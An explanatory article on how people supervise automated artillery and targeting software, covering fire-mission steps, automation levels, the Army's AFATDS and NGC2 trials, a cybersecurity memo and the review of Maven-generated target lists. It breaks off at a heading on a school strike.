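# Human supervision of automated fire support and other time-critical action systems

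## Fire support and the people who supervise it

Fire support is artillery, mortar, rocket, missile, naval or air attack delivered to help forces on the ground. American doctrine also includes electronic attack and cyberspace operations (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Joint Fire Support*, 2019). Fire support still consists mainly of shells, rockets, missiles and bombs, and the people who launch them often cannot see what they will hit. A gun crew, for example, may be behind a hill many kilometres from the target.

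For that reason, several people in turn handle a fire mission, which is one request for fire and everything done to carry it out. One soldier sees the target, a headquarters checks that friendly troops are clear of it, and someone else works out where to point the gun. Each handover is a chance to catch a mistake, but it also takes time. Computers and battlefield sensors began to cut those delays during the Cold War, as Megan Ezekannagha, a field artillery officer, recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). When software takes over a step, the person who used to do it becomes its supervisor. How much the supervisor can still see and change depends on which step the software took over and how much time the mission leaves to check its work.

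### One artillery mission, step by step

Suppose an infantry platoon comes under machine-gun fire from a group of farm buildings. Under American procedure, the forward observer, an artillery soldier who moves with the platoon, acts first. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-30*, an older manual on observed fire, compares the observer to the system's eyes, the fire direction centre to its brain and the guns to its brawn. The observer has to identify and locate the enemy, which requires first knowing the observer's own position. The Army expected an observer with only a map, a compass and binoculars to be off by about 500 metres on average, no better than in the Second World War. Laser range finders and position-finding equipment cut that error considerably. Every later calculation starts from the observer's coordinates, so any error in them carries through.

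The observer then radios the call for fire. It has six elements: who is calling, what kind of mission, where the target is, what the target is, how to engage it, and how to control the fire. On land the observer groups them into three transmissions, as the training site Honest MOS explains, and the fire direction centre reads each one back before the next begins. The read-back catches a misheard digit but not one that the observer got wrong.

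The company fire support officer, an artillery lieutenant with the infantry company, monitors every call and watches for friendly troops near the target. The officer also decides beforehand how tightly to control each observer. A well-trained observer may call on any available guns while the officer only listens. Others may call on only one assigned unit, and the least experienced must go through the officer's headquarters each time, which is slower.

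Somebody must also decide that the target is one the force may attack and wants to attack. The U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) divides this decision into vetting and validation. Vetting checks whether the intelligence is accurate about what the object is and where it is. In validation, the commander approves the target if attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's orders on when it may shoot. Vetting does not cover the law, so a target can pass it and still be unlawful to attack. A separate no-strike list covers objects that the law or the rules of engagement protect.

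When a platoon is under fire, no board meets, so the observer and the fire support officer apply guidance that the commander issued earlier. *FM 6-30* already made them responsible for choosing a lawful target and lawful means. Its example of what to avoid is firing a whole battalion of howitzers at one sniper in a crowded town. A mistake in validating the target leads to an accurate attack on the wrong thing. Later steps seldom correct the mistake because they deal mainly with where the shell will land.

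The next step is clearance of fires, the check that the shot is authorised and will not endanger friendly troops, aircraft or protected places. The commander of the troops on the ground is responsible for this check and normally delegates it to the headquarters staff. Doctrine requires explicit approval, and Pat Proctor, then the senior fire support trainer at the Army's Joint Readiness Training Center, quoted the rule "Silence is not consent" in the U.S. Army Field Artillery Branch's *Redleg Update* (2016). The staff compare the target with the lines and areas on the map that permit or forbid fire, then call the battalion that holds the ground. That battalion may have to ask its companies where the leading soldiers are, and the companies may have to ask their platoons. The staff must also consult whoever controls the airspace before clearing it.

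Getting these approvals is slow. Over four training rotations at Proctor's centre, missions other than those against enemy artillery took about eleven minutes on average from reaching the brigade's fires cell, the staff section that handles them, to the first round. The cell itself averaged about eight minutes. The averages for the separate levels add up to more than the total, so the steps probably overlapped. Approving a mission by mistake at this stage can kill friendly soldiers or bring down an aircraft, but the platoon goes without help if approval is delayed or wrongly refused.

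The fire direction centre turns the request into orders for the guns. At battalion level, its staff decide how to attack the target, including which battery fires and what ammunition it uses. At battery level, they compute the firing data, such as the direction and elevation of the barrel, the propellant charge and the fuze setting. They also check the range, the ammunition and any high ground in the shell's path. An error at this stage can put the shell in the wrong place even if every earlier step was correct.

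The gun crew sets, loads and fires the gun. It can check its settings against the order it received but can verify little else. A wrong setting has the same effect as a wrong calculation, and nobody can recall an ordinary shell once it is fired.

The observer watches the impact and, if necessary, sends corrections until the rounds land on the target. *FM 6-30* treats this adjustment mostly as a drawback, since it warns the enemy and uses ammunition, and it urges observers to hit with the first round. But adjustment is also a check, because a single round landing in the wrong field exposes a bad coordinate before the whole battery fires on it. A force that skips adjustment loses this check.

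The last step is the assessment, in which the observer reports what the fire did and the staff decide whether to fire again. If the report is wrong, they waste ammunition on a wreck or leave a working machine gun in place. Without a report, a strike on the wrong people may go unnoticed. Ezekannagha writes that units often delay or omit the assessment.

### Planned and dynamic targeting

The Army's targeting cycle has four functions: decide, detect, deliver and assess. Deliberate targeting works through them in advance for planned targets. Some of these targets are scheduled for attack at a set time. Others are on call, so the staff prepare the attack and wait for the moment to order it. Dynamic targeting handles targets that were not in the plan, either because the staff knew they were in the area but had prepared no attack (unplanned) or because nobody expected them there (unanticipated).

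In a planned attack, the staff can choose the best sensor and weapon, settle the airspace and estimate the harm to civilians in advance. At the highest headquarters, developing a target can take weeks or months. In a dynamic attack, the staff must address the same questions after the target has appeared, and the target may soon leave or do damage. An enemy howitzer that has just fired, for example, will try to move before return fire lands. In their doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that such an engagement may take minutes instead of hours or days, but they still require identification and validation. They also accept that a single aircrew may sometimes perform every step, including the decision to engage, in which case no one else checks the work.

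Hurried targeting is not rare. In *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting*, Odom describes divisions in large staff exercises that all abandoned their deliberate plan on the day of execution and hunted targets as they appeared. Odom is a retired general who mentors such exercises, and the claim rests on observation, without counts. Odom also finds the doctrinal line between deliberate and dynamic targeting blurred. For example, it is unclear whether a target counts as planned if it is on the list but a different sensor finds it several kilometres from where the plan put it. Odom attributes the shift away from deliberate plans to satellites and drones, which can switch from one area to another almost at once, so staffs rely less on predicting where the enemy will be.

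Reassigning sensors and weapons takes time, and the target's known position becomes outdated in the meantime. The officer who turns intelligence into targets can also process only a limited number an hour. Odom recommends more people and better organisation. Others propose using software to relieve the same bottleneck.

### Supervisory control and the loop

*Automation* (2003), part of the design standard of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a person used to do. Automation rarely removes people altogether. They usually keep supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated process, watches it and intervenes, instead of doing the task. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe the contact between person and computer as intermittent.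 The operator gives commands and receives feedback, and the computer runs the process in between.

Air defence went through this change early. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, begin with gun crews who saw or heard an aircraft and fired if it threatened them. Operators of later missile systems manage a stock of missiles against many threats at once, while software recommends or makes the engagement decisions. The research they review links the new role to supervisors losing track of the situation and to the decay of their skills. Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice even when available evidence contradicts it.

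A supervisor can be in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve each action before the system takes it, which Cummings and colleagues call management by consent. A person on the loop can stop an action, but the system goes ahead if nobody does, which they call management by exception. A person out of the loop can't approve or stop the individual action, but may have set limits on it beforehand. The distinction predates the software and also applies to people supervising people. Proctor's rule that silence is not consent puts the headquarters in the loop for every shot, whereas a company fire support officer who only listens to a trusted observer is on the loop.

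Writers do not always keep to these meanings. Jesse Crifasi, a former Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute, wants commanders to keep the final say over lethal force and calls this "human-on-the-loop". If this means that a commander approves each attack, it is human-in-the-loop control. Crifasi also makes a more concrete proposal that does not depend on the term, which is that doctrine should name the decision points where a person must act.

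### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a finer scale, with ten levels. Hawley and colleagues give a later version by Sheridan, which comes to this:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Lays out all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a few |
| 4 | Proposes one |
| 5 | Carries out its proposal once the person approves |
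| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and its own logic settles whether the person is informed |
| 10 | Acts alone and disregards the person |

A person is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6 and, for any single action, out of the loop from level 7. How much control the supervisor has at level 6 depends heavily on the length of the veto period. If a supervisor needs a minute to check a target but has only fifteen seconds to veto the action, level 6 works much like level 7.

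A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore assign separate levels of automation to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. They add that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them, so a designer who raises the level of one function also changes somebody's job.

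A mission against an enemy howitzer can be highly automated in analysis but manual in firing. To gather information, soldiers position and run a weapon-locating radar, which tracks the incoming shell and calculates where it came from. For the analysis, the Army has the Maven Smart System, software that merges data from many sensors, scores possible targets and puts them in a ranked queue with the paperwork already filled in. In the configuration that Ezekannagha describes as decision support, an officer then validates the nomination (the proposal to attack the target), which puts the decision at about level 4. If the force fires back with a towed howitzer, soldiers load and fire it by hand, at or near level 1.

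The term "human-controlled" accurately describes the last two functions of such a system but gives little information about the first two. The officer chooses from a queue that software has already sorted, and the gun crew never sees the queue. Showing more detail would not easily solve this problem. Cummings and colleagues report preliminary results from military personnel who matched missiles to missions using one of two displays. Users of a display that listed the details and left most of the work to them found the workload excessive. Users of a graphical display, where an algorithm narrowed the choices, felt they had too little detail to understand the problem fully.

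### Coordination, timing and identification

Failures in fire support fall into three broad kinds, and software can reduce or worsen each of them. In a coordination failure, people or machines that should be working from the same information are working from different information. Proctor saw this constantly in training. Brigades arrived believing that the Army's artillery software, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, kept everyone's map of forbidden and permitted areas the same. In the field, some terminals were on a secure network, some were on radio and some were not communicating at all, so units disagreed about which restrictions were in force. Some units stopped safe missions, while others let through missions that would have killed civilians or friendly soldiers in a real war.

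A timing failure occurs when a correct decision comes too late. The guns may fire on a position the enemy has left, or a supervisor may recognise an error too late to stop the shot. Faster processing makes the first failure less likely, but it helps with the second only if some of the saved time goes to checking.

In an identification failure, the weapon goes where its users intended, but they have mistaken the target for something else. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British aircraft and an American one in this way. Artillery can fail similarly because a weapon-locating radar shows where a gun was when it fired, but not what else is there or whether the gun has since moved.

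## The time available for a fire mission and the steps software takes over

### The counterfire time budget

Counterfire is fire aimed at enemy artillery, rockets or mortars. In proactive counterfire, the force attacks those weapons before they fire. In reactive counterfire, it attacks them after they have fired and shown a radar where they are. Reactive counterfire succeeds only if the reply lands before the enemy crew leaves:

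detection + validation + clearance + computation + transmission + flight < time until the enemy leaves

Ezekannagha, writing for the Lieber Institute, notes that the U.S. Army has no fixed time standard for counterfire. Because flight time depends on physics and the enemy decides when to leave, the force can mainly shorten the steps between detection and launch. The Army's usual radar, the Q-53, already reports a firing position almost at once.

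Ezekannagha's example is a target 50 kilometres from a rocket launcher. The rocket needs about one minute to get there, which implies an average speed of more than 800 metres a second. Validation, clearance, approval and transmission take another one to two minutes at best. The rocket therefore lands two to three minutes after detection if nothing goes wrong. Here is how much time that leaves for further checks:

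| Enemy leaves after | Time left after subtracting flight | Time left for further checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 0 to 1 minute |
| 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 to 3 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 9 minutes | 7 to 8 minutes |

The best case already includes a very quick human approval. The last column shows the time left for anything more, such as asking a company where its patrols are or pointing a drone at the firing position. Ezekannagha doesn't mention aiming the launcher in the estimate, so a crew that isn't ready to fire also uses some of this time. If the enemy leaves after three minutes, an officer can do little more than confirm what is already on the screen. Ten minutes is enough to call the battalion that holds the ground and perhaps to get a second sensor onto the target.

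Units often work far more slowly than the best case. A brigade that took eleven minutes to handle counterfire, the average in Proctor's training rotations, would miss even an enemy who takes ten minutes to move. Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* reports that forces in Ukraine must move within seven to eight minutes to avoid return fire. Against an enemy who moves that quickly, Ezekannagha's best case leaves four to six minutes for further checks.

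A staff can save time by running checks in parallel. In an invented example, validation takes 60 seconds, clearing the ground 90, clearing the airspace 120, and computing and sending the order 30. Done in sequence, these steps take five minutes. With a minute of flight, the rocket arrives one minute too late to hit an enemy that stays in place for five minutes. If the three checks run at the same time, the rocket arrives after three and a half minutes, which is 90 seconds before that enemy leaves but still 30 seconds too late for one that stays only three minutes. Speeding up validation or the ground check would not make the rocket arrive any sooner, because the airspace check takes the longest.

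Parallel checks have two drawbacks. They need separate people, because an officer who receives three alerts at once still has to read them one after another. They also all start from the same coordinates, so if validation moves the target by 400 metres, the staff may have cleared the wrong place and have to start again.

### AFATDS and decisions made in advance

The other way to save time is to settle questions before the target appears. The Army has done this since the 1990s with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), its main artillery software. Colonel James Boatner, then the Army's manager for such systems, explained the software's settings, which users call guidance, in the Army journal Field Artillery (2002). He argued that commanders should personally approve the most important settings.

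AFATDS does not simply process requests in the order they arrive. It gives each mission a value from 0 to 100, based on the type of target, whether the target is on a prepared on-call list, whether the request comes from a unit with priority, and whether the target lies in an area that the staff have marked as important. The commander can rank these factors or weight them. Boatner's example gives no weight to on-call targets and uses the other three:

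mission value = 0.7 × target type + 0.2 × unit priority + 0.1 × area of interest

Suppose an observer from a low-priority unit reports a rocket launcher outside any marked area. If the launcher scores 95 for target type and zero for the other factors, the mission is worth 66.5. An observer from the priority unit reports a supply truck in a marked area, which scores 30 for target type and 100 for each of the other factors. That mission is worth 51, so the launcher comes first. If the commander had ranked unit priority above target type, the truck would come first. The commander chooses this ranking during setup, before either observer reports a target.

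Other settings limit which weapons the software can propose. A scarce missile, for example, can have a minimum mission value, so that AFATDS never proposes it for a truck. The commander can also exclude types of target.

AFATDS also does part of the clearance of fires. It adds a buffer around the aim point to allow for the weapon's effects, then checks the buffered area against the zones and restricted areas on its map. If there is a conflict, it sends a clearance request to the unit that set the restriction. An Army guide recommended buffers of 300 metres for cannon and rockets and 500 metres for air attack. In a 2001 exercise with a simulated urban population, the artillery commander of the 4th Infantry Division used 600 metres for cannon and 2,000 metres for rocket launchers. The larger buffers produced many more clearance requests, but Boatner reports that they kept civilian casualties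 to a minimum and that the brigade commanders still found the fire responsive.

The automatic check assumed that observers had cleared any shot they called for inside their own unit's zone. In the 2002 version, the symbols for friendly units on the map did not trigger a request, though the Army planned to add that check later. The absence of a warning therefore meant only that the mission broke no restriction that someone had entered.

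Such restrictions can also go out of date. Colonel Charles Allen, the division's artillery commander, wrote in the same issue that AFATDS had several times flagged built-up areas that were in fact empty or held only enemy troops. The staff learned this because they consulted a civil affairs officer in response to the warning. The opposite error is more dangerous, because if civilians had moved into an area that the map showed as unrestricted, AFATDS would have given no warning and the staff would have had no reason to ask.

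Finally, the commander chooses the intervention points, which are rules that hold a mission until an operator has reviewed it. Boatner warned that fire cannot be responsive if every headquarters holds every mission, and recommended "management by exception", or on-the-loop control. One sample rule holds lower-priority missions with a value under 50 and lets everything more urgent through automatically. This protects ammunition and the operators' time but does little to catch a mistaken identification, because a truck wrongly reported as a rocket launcher gets a high value and skips the review.

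Boatner also shows how the rules might work across a brigade. A request goes from the observer to the battalion's fire support staff, then to the brigade's, then to the artillery battalion and finally to the guns. If the software picks cannon and finds no conflict, the request passes through both fire support staffs without stopping, so those staffs are on the loop at best. The first person who must approve it is an operator at the artillery battalion, who is in the loop.

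The operator can accept, change or reject the software's recommendation. Major Alford Williams explained in Field Artillery that, in the version the Army was about to field in 2002, the fire direction officer had to open the screens showing the alternative weapons and the computed firing data before accepting a recommendation. This is a useful safeguard, though an officer in a hurry can open a screen without reading it.

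The 4th Infantry Division already had a standard of 59 seconds or less from acquiring a target to firing, its former commander, Lieutenant General Benjamin Griffin, told the journal. He added that missions close to friendly soldiers took longer, and that the Army had to assess carefully when a person must step in. The interview does not include how often the division met this standard.

### The Artillery Execution Suite and TITAN

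AFATDS has become hard to update. Colonel Matt Paul, an Army project manager, said in DefenseScoop's *Army taking modular, microservice approach to next-generation fires system* that adding one new type of munition could take a year because programmers had to untangle the old code first. The Army planned its replacement, the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS), as separate tools for fire support, tactical fire direction (choosing the unit and ammunition) and technical fire direction (computing the firing data). Soldiers at the guns could then use only the technical fire direction tool, which would simplify their work but show them less of the mission they were carrying out.

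AXS is one application within Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's programme to move intelligence, logistics, airspace control and artillery from separate systems onto shared data. NGC2 has four layers: transport (radios and satellite links), computing infrastructure, data and applications. The defence technology company Anduril led the team that built the prototype for the 4th Infantry Division, and Lockheed Martin led a parallel effort for the 25th.

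Breaking Defense describes the process the Army wants to speed up. A division's strike cell first vets the target, largely by hand. The Joint Air-Ground Integration Cell, which manages the airspace, then chooses the kind of weapon. If it chooses artillery, a fire control element picks the unit, and that unit's fire direction centre passes the mission to the gun. Each group traditionally had its own system, so it had to wait for the group before it to pass on the target. With shared data, they could in principle all see a new target at once and run more of their checks in parallel.

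The Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN), a ground station designed by the software company Palantir, works earlier in the process. It combines data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors. Ezekannagha places it between intelligence work and the start of a fire mission, closer to the weapons than the Maven Smart System. TITAN can take a firing position from the Q-53, add other intelligence about the location and a confidence estimate, and give an officer a structured recommendation. Another program, ASTARTE, looks for conflicts with aircraft.

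If TITAN takes only seconds to find the context that the radar lacks, the officer can spend the remaining time judging it, but Ezekannagha gives no processing times for TITAN. The benefit also depends on how recent the intelligence is. An hour-old satellite image may show a school beside the firing position, but not whether the howitzer is still there.

### Trials from Ivy Sting 1 to Capstone 6

The 4th Infantry Division tested the NGC2 prototype at Fort Carson, Colorado, in a series of exercises named Ivy Sting. *‘It’s about lethal formations’* (Heininger, 2025) reports that for the first exercise, in September 2025, the division received AXS on a Sunday night, trained on it the next day and fired a howitzer with it that afternoon. The division commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, later described the test as one observer, one gun and one round. Later that week, crews fired with AXS and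 AFATDS side by side. Officials told Breaking Defense that the exercise was a validation and did not stress the system. For instance, the staff did not have to choose between several weapons.

Ivy Sting 2, in November, used three guns and a drone. Engineers had spent a week training image-recognition software on the old vehicles that the division uses as targets. When the software identified one of them as a tank in the drone's video, it generated a fire mission. In the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), the transcript of a press briefing, Ellis acknowledged that the test involved a single target whose location the division roughly knew. The test therefore showed that the connection worked, but not how well the software would tell a tank from a tractor in unfamiliar country. Joseph Welch, who led NGC2 for the Army, said that soldiers could quickly reject false detections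 and that their responses were a form of training for the models. If so, a supervisor who hurriedly accepts a false detection may train the software to repeat it.

At that briefing, the artillery battalion's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Dana Lafarier, expected the next release of AXS, due at the end of November, to handle every type of mission a unit needed. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that AXS could not compute some of the missions at Ivy Sting 3 in December. The guns did fire, but one soldier called the result an "admin shoot", meaning an exercise that meets a requirement without the intensity of tactical training. Ellis said that the software was "not quite ready" and that the part in question had not been due until January. The division still met 11 of its 13 main objectives.

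At Ivy Sting 4, a later exercise that ended in February 2026, the division fired six networked artillery systems, up from one, according to Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype*. One squadron also practised working without a connection to the division's cloud. It kept track of the battle on its own, found a simulated jammer without using a satellite feed and attacked it with mortars. ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Martin, Army Demonstrates NGC2 Prototype* describes how the 25th Infantry Division in the Pacific used Lockheed Martin's version to link drone video and electronic sensors to howitzers and rocket launchers.

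In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division ran Ivy Mass, a division-wide exercise in which an Army team attacked the network with jamming and cyber operations. Bailey and Walker (2026), in *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*, report that every forward observer carried a device that fed data into AXS. The fire support officer could follow a mission from beginning to end. This may be the clearest gain for supervision in the series, since an officer who can see what stage a mission has reached has a better chance of stopping it before the gun fires.

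The prototype's largest test was Project Convergence Capstone 6, held in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, in the Californian desert. About 10,000 soldiers from the division took part, against a live opposing force. Computer simulations added more friendly and enemy forces to load the network with realistic traffic, and more than 100 assessors collected data (Borgeson, 2026, *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*). Ellis said the common picture of friendly and enemy positions had worked well and helped the division deliver fire (Axios, 2026, *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*).

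Soldiers interviewed for DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) valued the live location tracking and some of the AI applications. They also described overheating equipment, fairly frequent lost connections and applications that did not show all the data they needed. Some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. For fire support, missing data is more serious than a dead screen, because a supervisor will notice a blank screen but may not notice that a map has stopped showing one platoon.

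The Army nevertheless decided to extend NGC2 to more units, starting with the headquarters of I Corps in Washington state. In October it awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build more applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

### How much faster the new system is

The trials produced many statements about speed but few measurements. The most concrete comparison comes from the preparations for Ivy Sting 1, when soldiers spent more than two hours troubleshooting the old equipment because of an error in how it counts days. On the same day, the howitzer with AXS was connected and ready before its crew had finished digging it in. This large difference in setup time matters because a crew cannot fire while it is still troubleshooting. But the comparison covers only one day and doesn't show how long either system takes to process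 a fire mission once it works.

Anduril made a stronger claim in an article on its website, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). It described 26 live missions in which the crew with AXS fired "in seconds" while the other crew struggled with delays. In the quoted passage, Anduril does not say when timing started and stopped. If timing started when the fire direction centre sent the order, it left out validation and clearance, which take up most of the time in an ordinary mission.

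Major Walt Ange, who ran the division's Joint Air-Ground Integration Cell, told The Washington Times that the division had gone "from minutes to, right now, seconds" on those steps. The newspaper reported that it had previously taken up to 20 minutes to make sure that the airspace, the soldiers on the ground and the weapon were ready. Ange was responsible for the process, so his account is better evidence than a company's advertisement, but it is still an estimate from someone working on the project. The comparison is also between the worst case of the old process and an unspecified case of the new one. The division was also firing on its own range, and Ellis had pointed out a month earlier that it owned the airspace there and that the airspace tools were only beginning to come together. Clearing a shot through airspace full of other forces' aircraft could take much longer.

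When a reporter asked how much time the image recognition saved, Ellis said it made the division faster but that there was no figure. Bailey and Walker list a shorter average time from sensor to decision among the goals of Ivy Mass but give no result. After Capstone 6, the U.S. Army announced that NGC2 had shortened the process and let soldiers attack more targets in less time, but it also gave no figures (*Army leaders*, 2026). The assessors at Capstone 6 may well have measured the difference.

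Some steps have hardly changed. Lafarier said positioning and aiming a platoon of three howitzers took about ten minutes or less. A platoon that must do this after the radar reports a target will probably be too late, however fast its software is. Faster processing therefore helps most when the guns are already in position and the remaining delay comes from people relaying and checking information.

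The new system is probably faster, especially to set up, and shared data probably removes some of the waiting between staffs. It is unclear how much time the system saves on a contested mission, or how the Army will use that time. If clearance drops from five minutes to one, a commander can use the other four to check the target again or to attack more targets. In its public statements, the Army emphasises attacking more targets.

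### Which approvals stayed human

People still decided whether to fire in the trials that the Army described in detail. At Ivy Sting 2, a reporter asked whether humans always had eyes on the target before that decision. Ellis said yes, and added that it was still early. The software passed uncertain detections to a person to decide, and a person also looked at those it rated high-confidence. At Ivy Mass, the fire support officer sent the mission to the guns.

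Nicole Drago, a fire control officer in the division's artillery, said before Ivy Mass that a new version of AXS would let the team test an "autonomous sensor-to-shooter" process at Capstone 6. Chomsky quotes the plan in *U.S. Army 4th Infantry Division tests next-generation command systems* but does not explain what "autonomous" meant. It could mean that data moves from sensor to gun without anyone retyping it while an officer still approves the shot, or that nobody approves the individual shot. The Army's and DefenseScoop's accounts of Capstone 6 do not mention the outcome.

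Army leaders also want fewer people to do the supervising. Major General Frank Lozano, who headed the Army's missile programmes, said in October 2025 that AI-enabled fire control would need fewer people and less of their time, but that the technology was not yet mature. But according to Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units*, people who have left the surveillance to software must catch up on the situation before they can decide. The time available for the mission has to include this step too. An officer who has followed the battle all morning may need ten seconds to judge a target, while one who has just been called to the screen by an alert may need two minutes. If the enemy allows only three minutes for the whole mission, the second officer can approve the shot in time only by trusting the recommendation.

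### The September 2025 security memo

Supervision also depends on whether the users and data in the system are genuine. On 5 September 2025, ten days before the first shot with AXS, Gabriele Chiulli of the Army's information office signed an internal memo rating the NGC2 prototype's risk as "very high" because an adversary could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, according to BNN Bloomberg.

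According to the memo, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what users did. The platform also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli explained that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

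In a system that directs artillery, these faults can misdirect fire as well as leak secrets. If an intruder can change a target's coordinates or delete a restricted area, even a careful officer may approve a shot at the wrong place. Without a log, investigators could not tell whether the officer, the software or an intruder had caused the error.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a normal process of finding and fixing problems. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’* reports Garciga as saying that the Army had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work. Brigadier General Shane Taylor, the responsible programme executive,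 told Army Times that the Army had reduced the risks "to an acceptable level" after Ivy Sting 1.

These assurances come from officials and companies with a stake in the programme. However, the Army did change its procedures. By August 2026, every new application had to pass code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers could use it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Security teams kept scanning the software after approval, and Army Cyber Command had tested the system's defences alongside the exercises over the previous year. The Army has also sped up approval. Welch said in November 2025 that it could bring a new application into the secure environment in days, where the process had normally taken almost a year. Security staff therefore also have less time to do their work.

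## Software-generated target lists and the human review of them

Officers in the early NGC2 trials had only a few targets to judge, but in a large air campaign software can propose hundreds in a day, and somebody has to check each one. The main American software for this is Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that also prepares targets for the Army's artillery. U.S. Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used it to prepare the opening strikes of the 2026 war with Iran. The people who checked those targets had the same job as an artillery officer reviewing nominated targets, but on a much larger scale and for strikes that did not support troops on the ground.

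### How a target reaches the reviewer

Maven merges more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A possible target can come from new imagery in which image-recognition software detects something like a missile launcher. The sighting is recent, but the software may have mistaken a fuel truck for a launcher. A target can also come from a database of places that analysts have already identified and studied, though a place may have changed since then. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), published by the news site Semafor, reports that military AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets and does less for fixed sites already on a list.

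Maven can then suggest which targets to attack and help staff plan the attacks, including the munitions and fuel required. Staff click and drag the parts of a plan together in one program, which takes minutes instead of hours or days. The result is a target package, a file showing the reviewer what the target is, where it is, why the force wants to attack it and with what weapon.

In targeting, language models are used mainly to scan and summarise documents, as Albergotti describes Anthropic's model Claude doing for Maven. An officer might read a one-paragraph summary instead of forty reports on a naval base. The summary may omit the one report that contradicts the others, and it can't include reports stored in systems the model can't access.

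The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Albergotti, however, writes that language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. The two accounts may partly describe the same work, since a model that summarises and sorts a list compiled by people could loosely be said to suggest targets. The difference matters for supervision because, if a model chose the targets, the reviewer may be the first person to judge them, rather than giving a second opinion on another person's choice.

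The reviewer mostly sees the finished target package, not the data behind it. A package built on a ten-year-old record can look as complete as one built on yesterday's imagery, unless the screen clearly shows when somebody last confirmed what the target is. The reviewer can open the underlying images and reports, but that takes time.

Maven's appeal is that it needs far fewer people. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) and found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour to accept or dismiss a target. If all 20 people did nothing but decide, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. The comparison with Iraq is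 about efficiency and doesn't show that 20 people catch as many mistakes as 2,000.

### The review load

The work of checking a list is easy to estimate:

reviewers needed = (targets × minutes per target) ÷ (60 × hours each reviewer has)

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, as the Los Angeles Times reports. For 1,000 targets, and reviewers who can each work ten hours, the formula gives these results:

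| Time per target | Total work | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 person-hours | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 person-hours | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 167 person-hours | 17 |
| 30 minutes | 500 person-hours | 50 |

The review times are illustrative, because the Pentagon has not published how long anyone spent on a target in Iran. A reviewer with 20 seconds can read the label and glance at a picture, while the same person with 30 minutes could compare a current satellite image with an old one, look the address up on a public map and ask a colleague about anything odd.

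The table assumes that one person reviews each target. In American practice, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders have traditionally all been involved. If four people each spend 30 minutes on every target, 1,000 targets take 2,000 person-hours. A force that chooses when to start a war can spread this work over the weeks before. It can also review most targets quickly and spend more time on the doubtful ones. If one person spends two minutes on each of 900 targets and two hours on each of the other 100, the total is 230 person-hours, less than half the 500 needed to spend 30 minutes on every target. But this only works if something reliably picks out the doubtful targets.

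Hiring more analysts doesn't help if one senior officer has to approve every doubtful target. Suppose software marks 300 of 1,000 target records as out of date, and the officer must approve each of these before it goes on the list. At five minutes each, the approvals take 25 hours. An officer with only a day must drop some targets or spend less time on each. The numbers are invented, but Centcom reportedly had a rule of this kind before the Iran strikes.

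Faster preparation makes the review harder in another way. In past conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, which included assessing how each one fitted the operation's objectives. Before the Iran strikes, Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. This assessment is part of validation, so the software had taken over some of the judgment as well as the paperwork. Staff who assemble a list by hand have to read the records and may notice problems. When software assembles the list, the formal review may be the first time anyone reads them.

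### The Minab school strike

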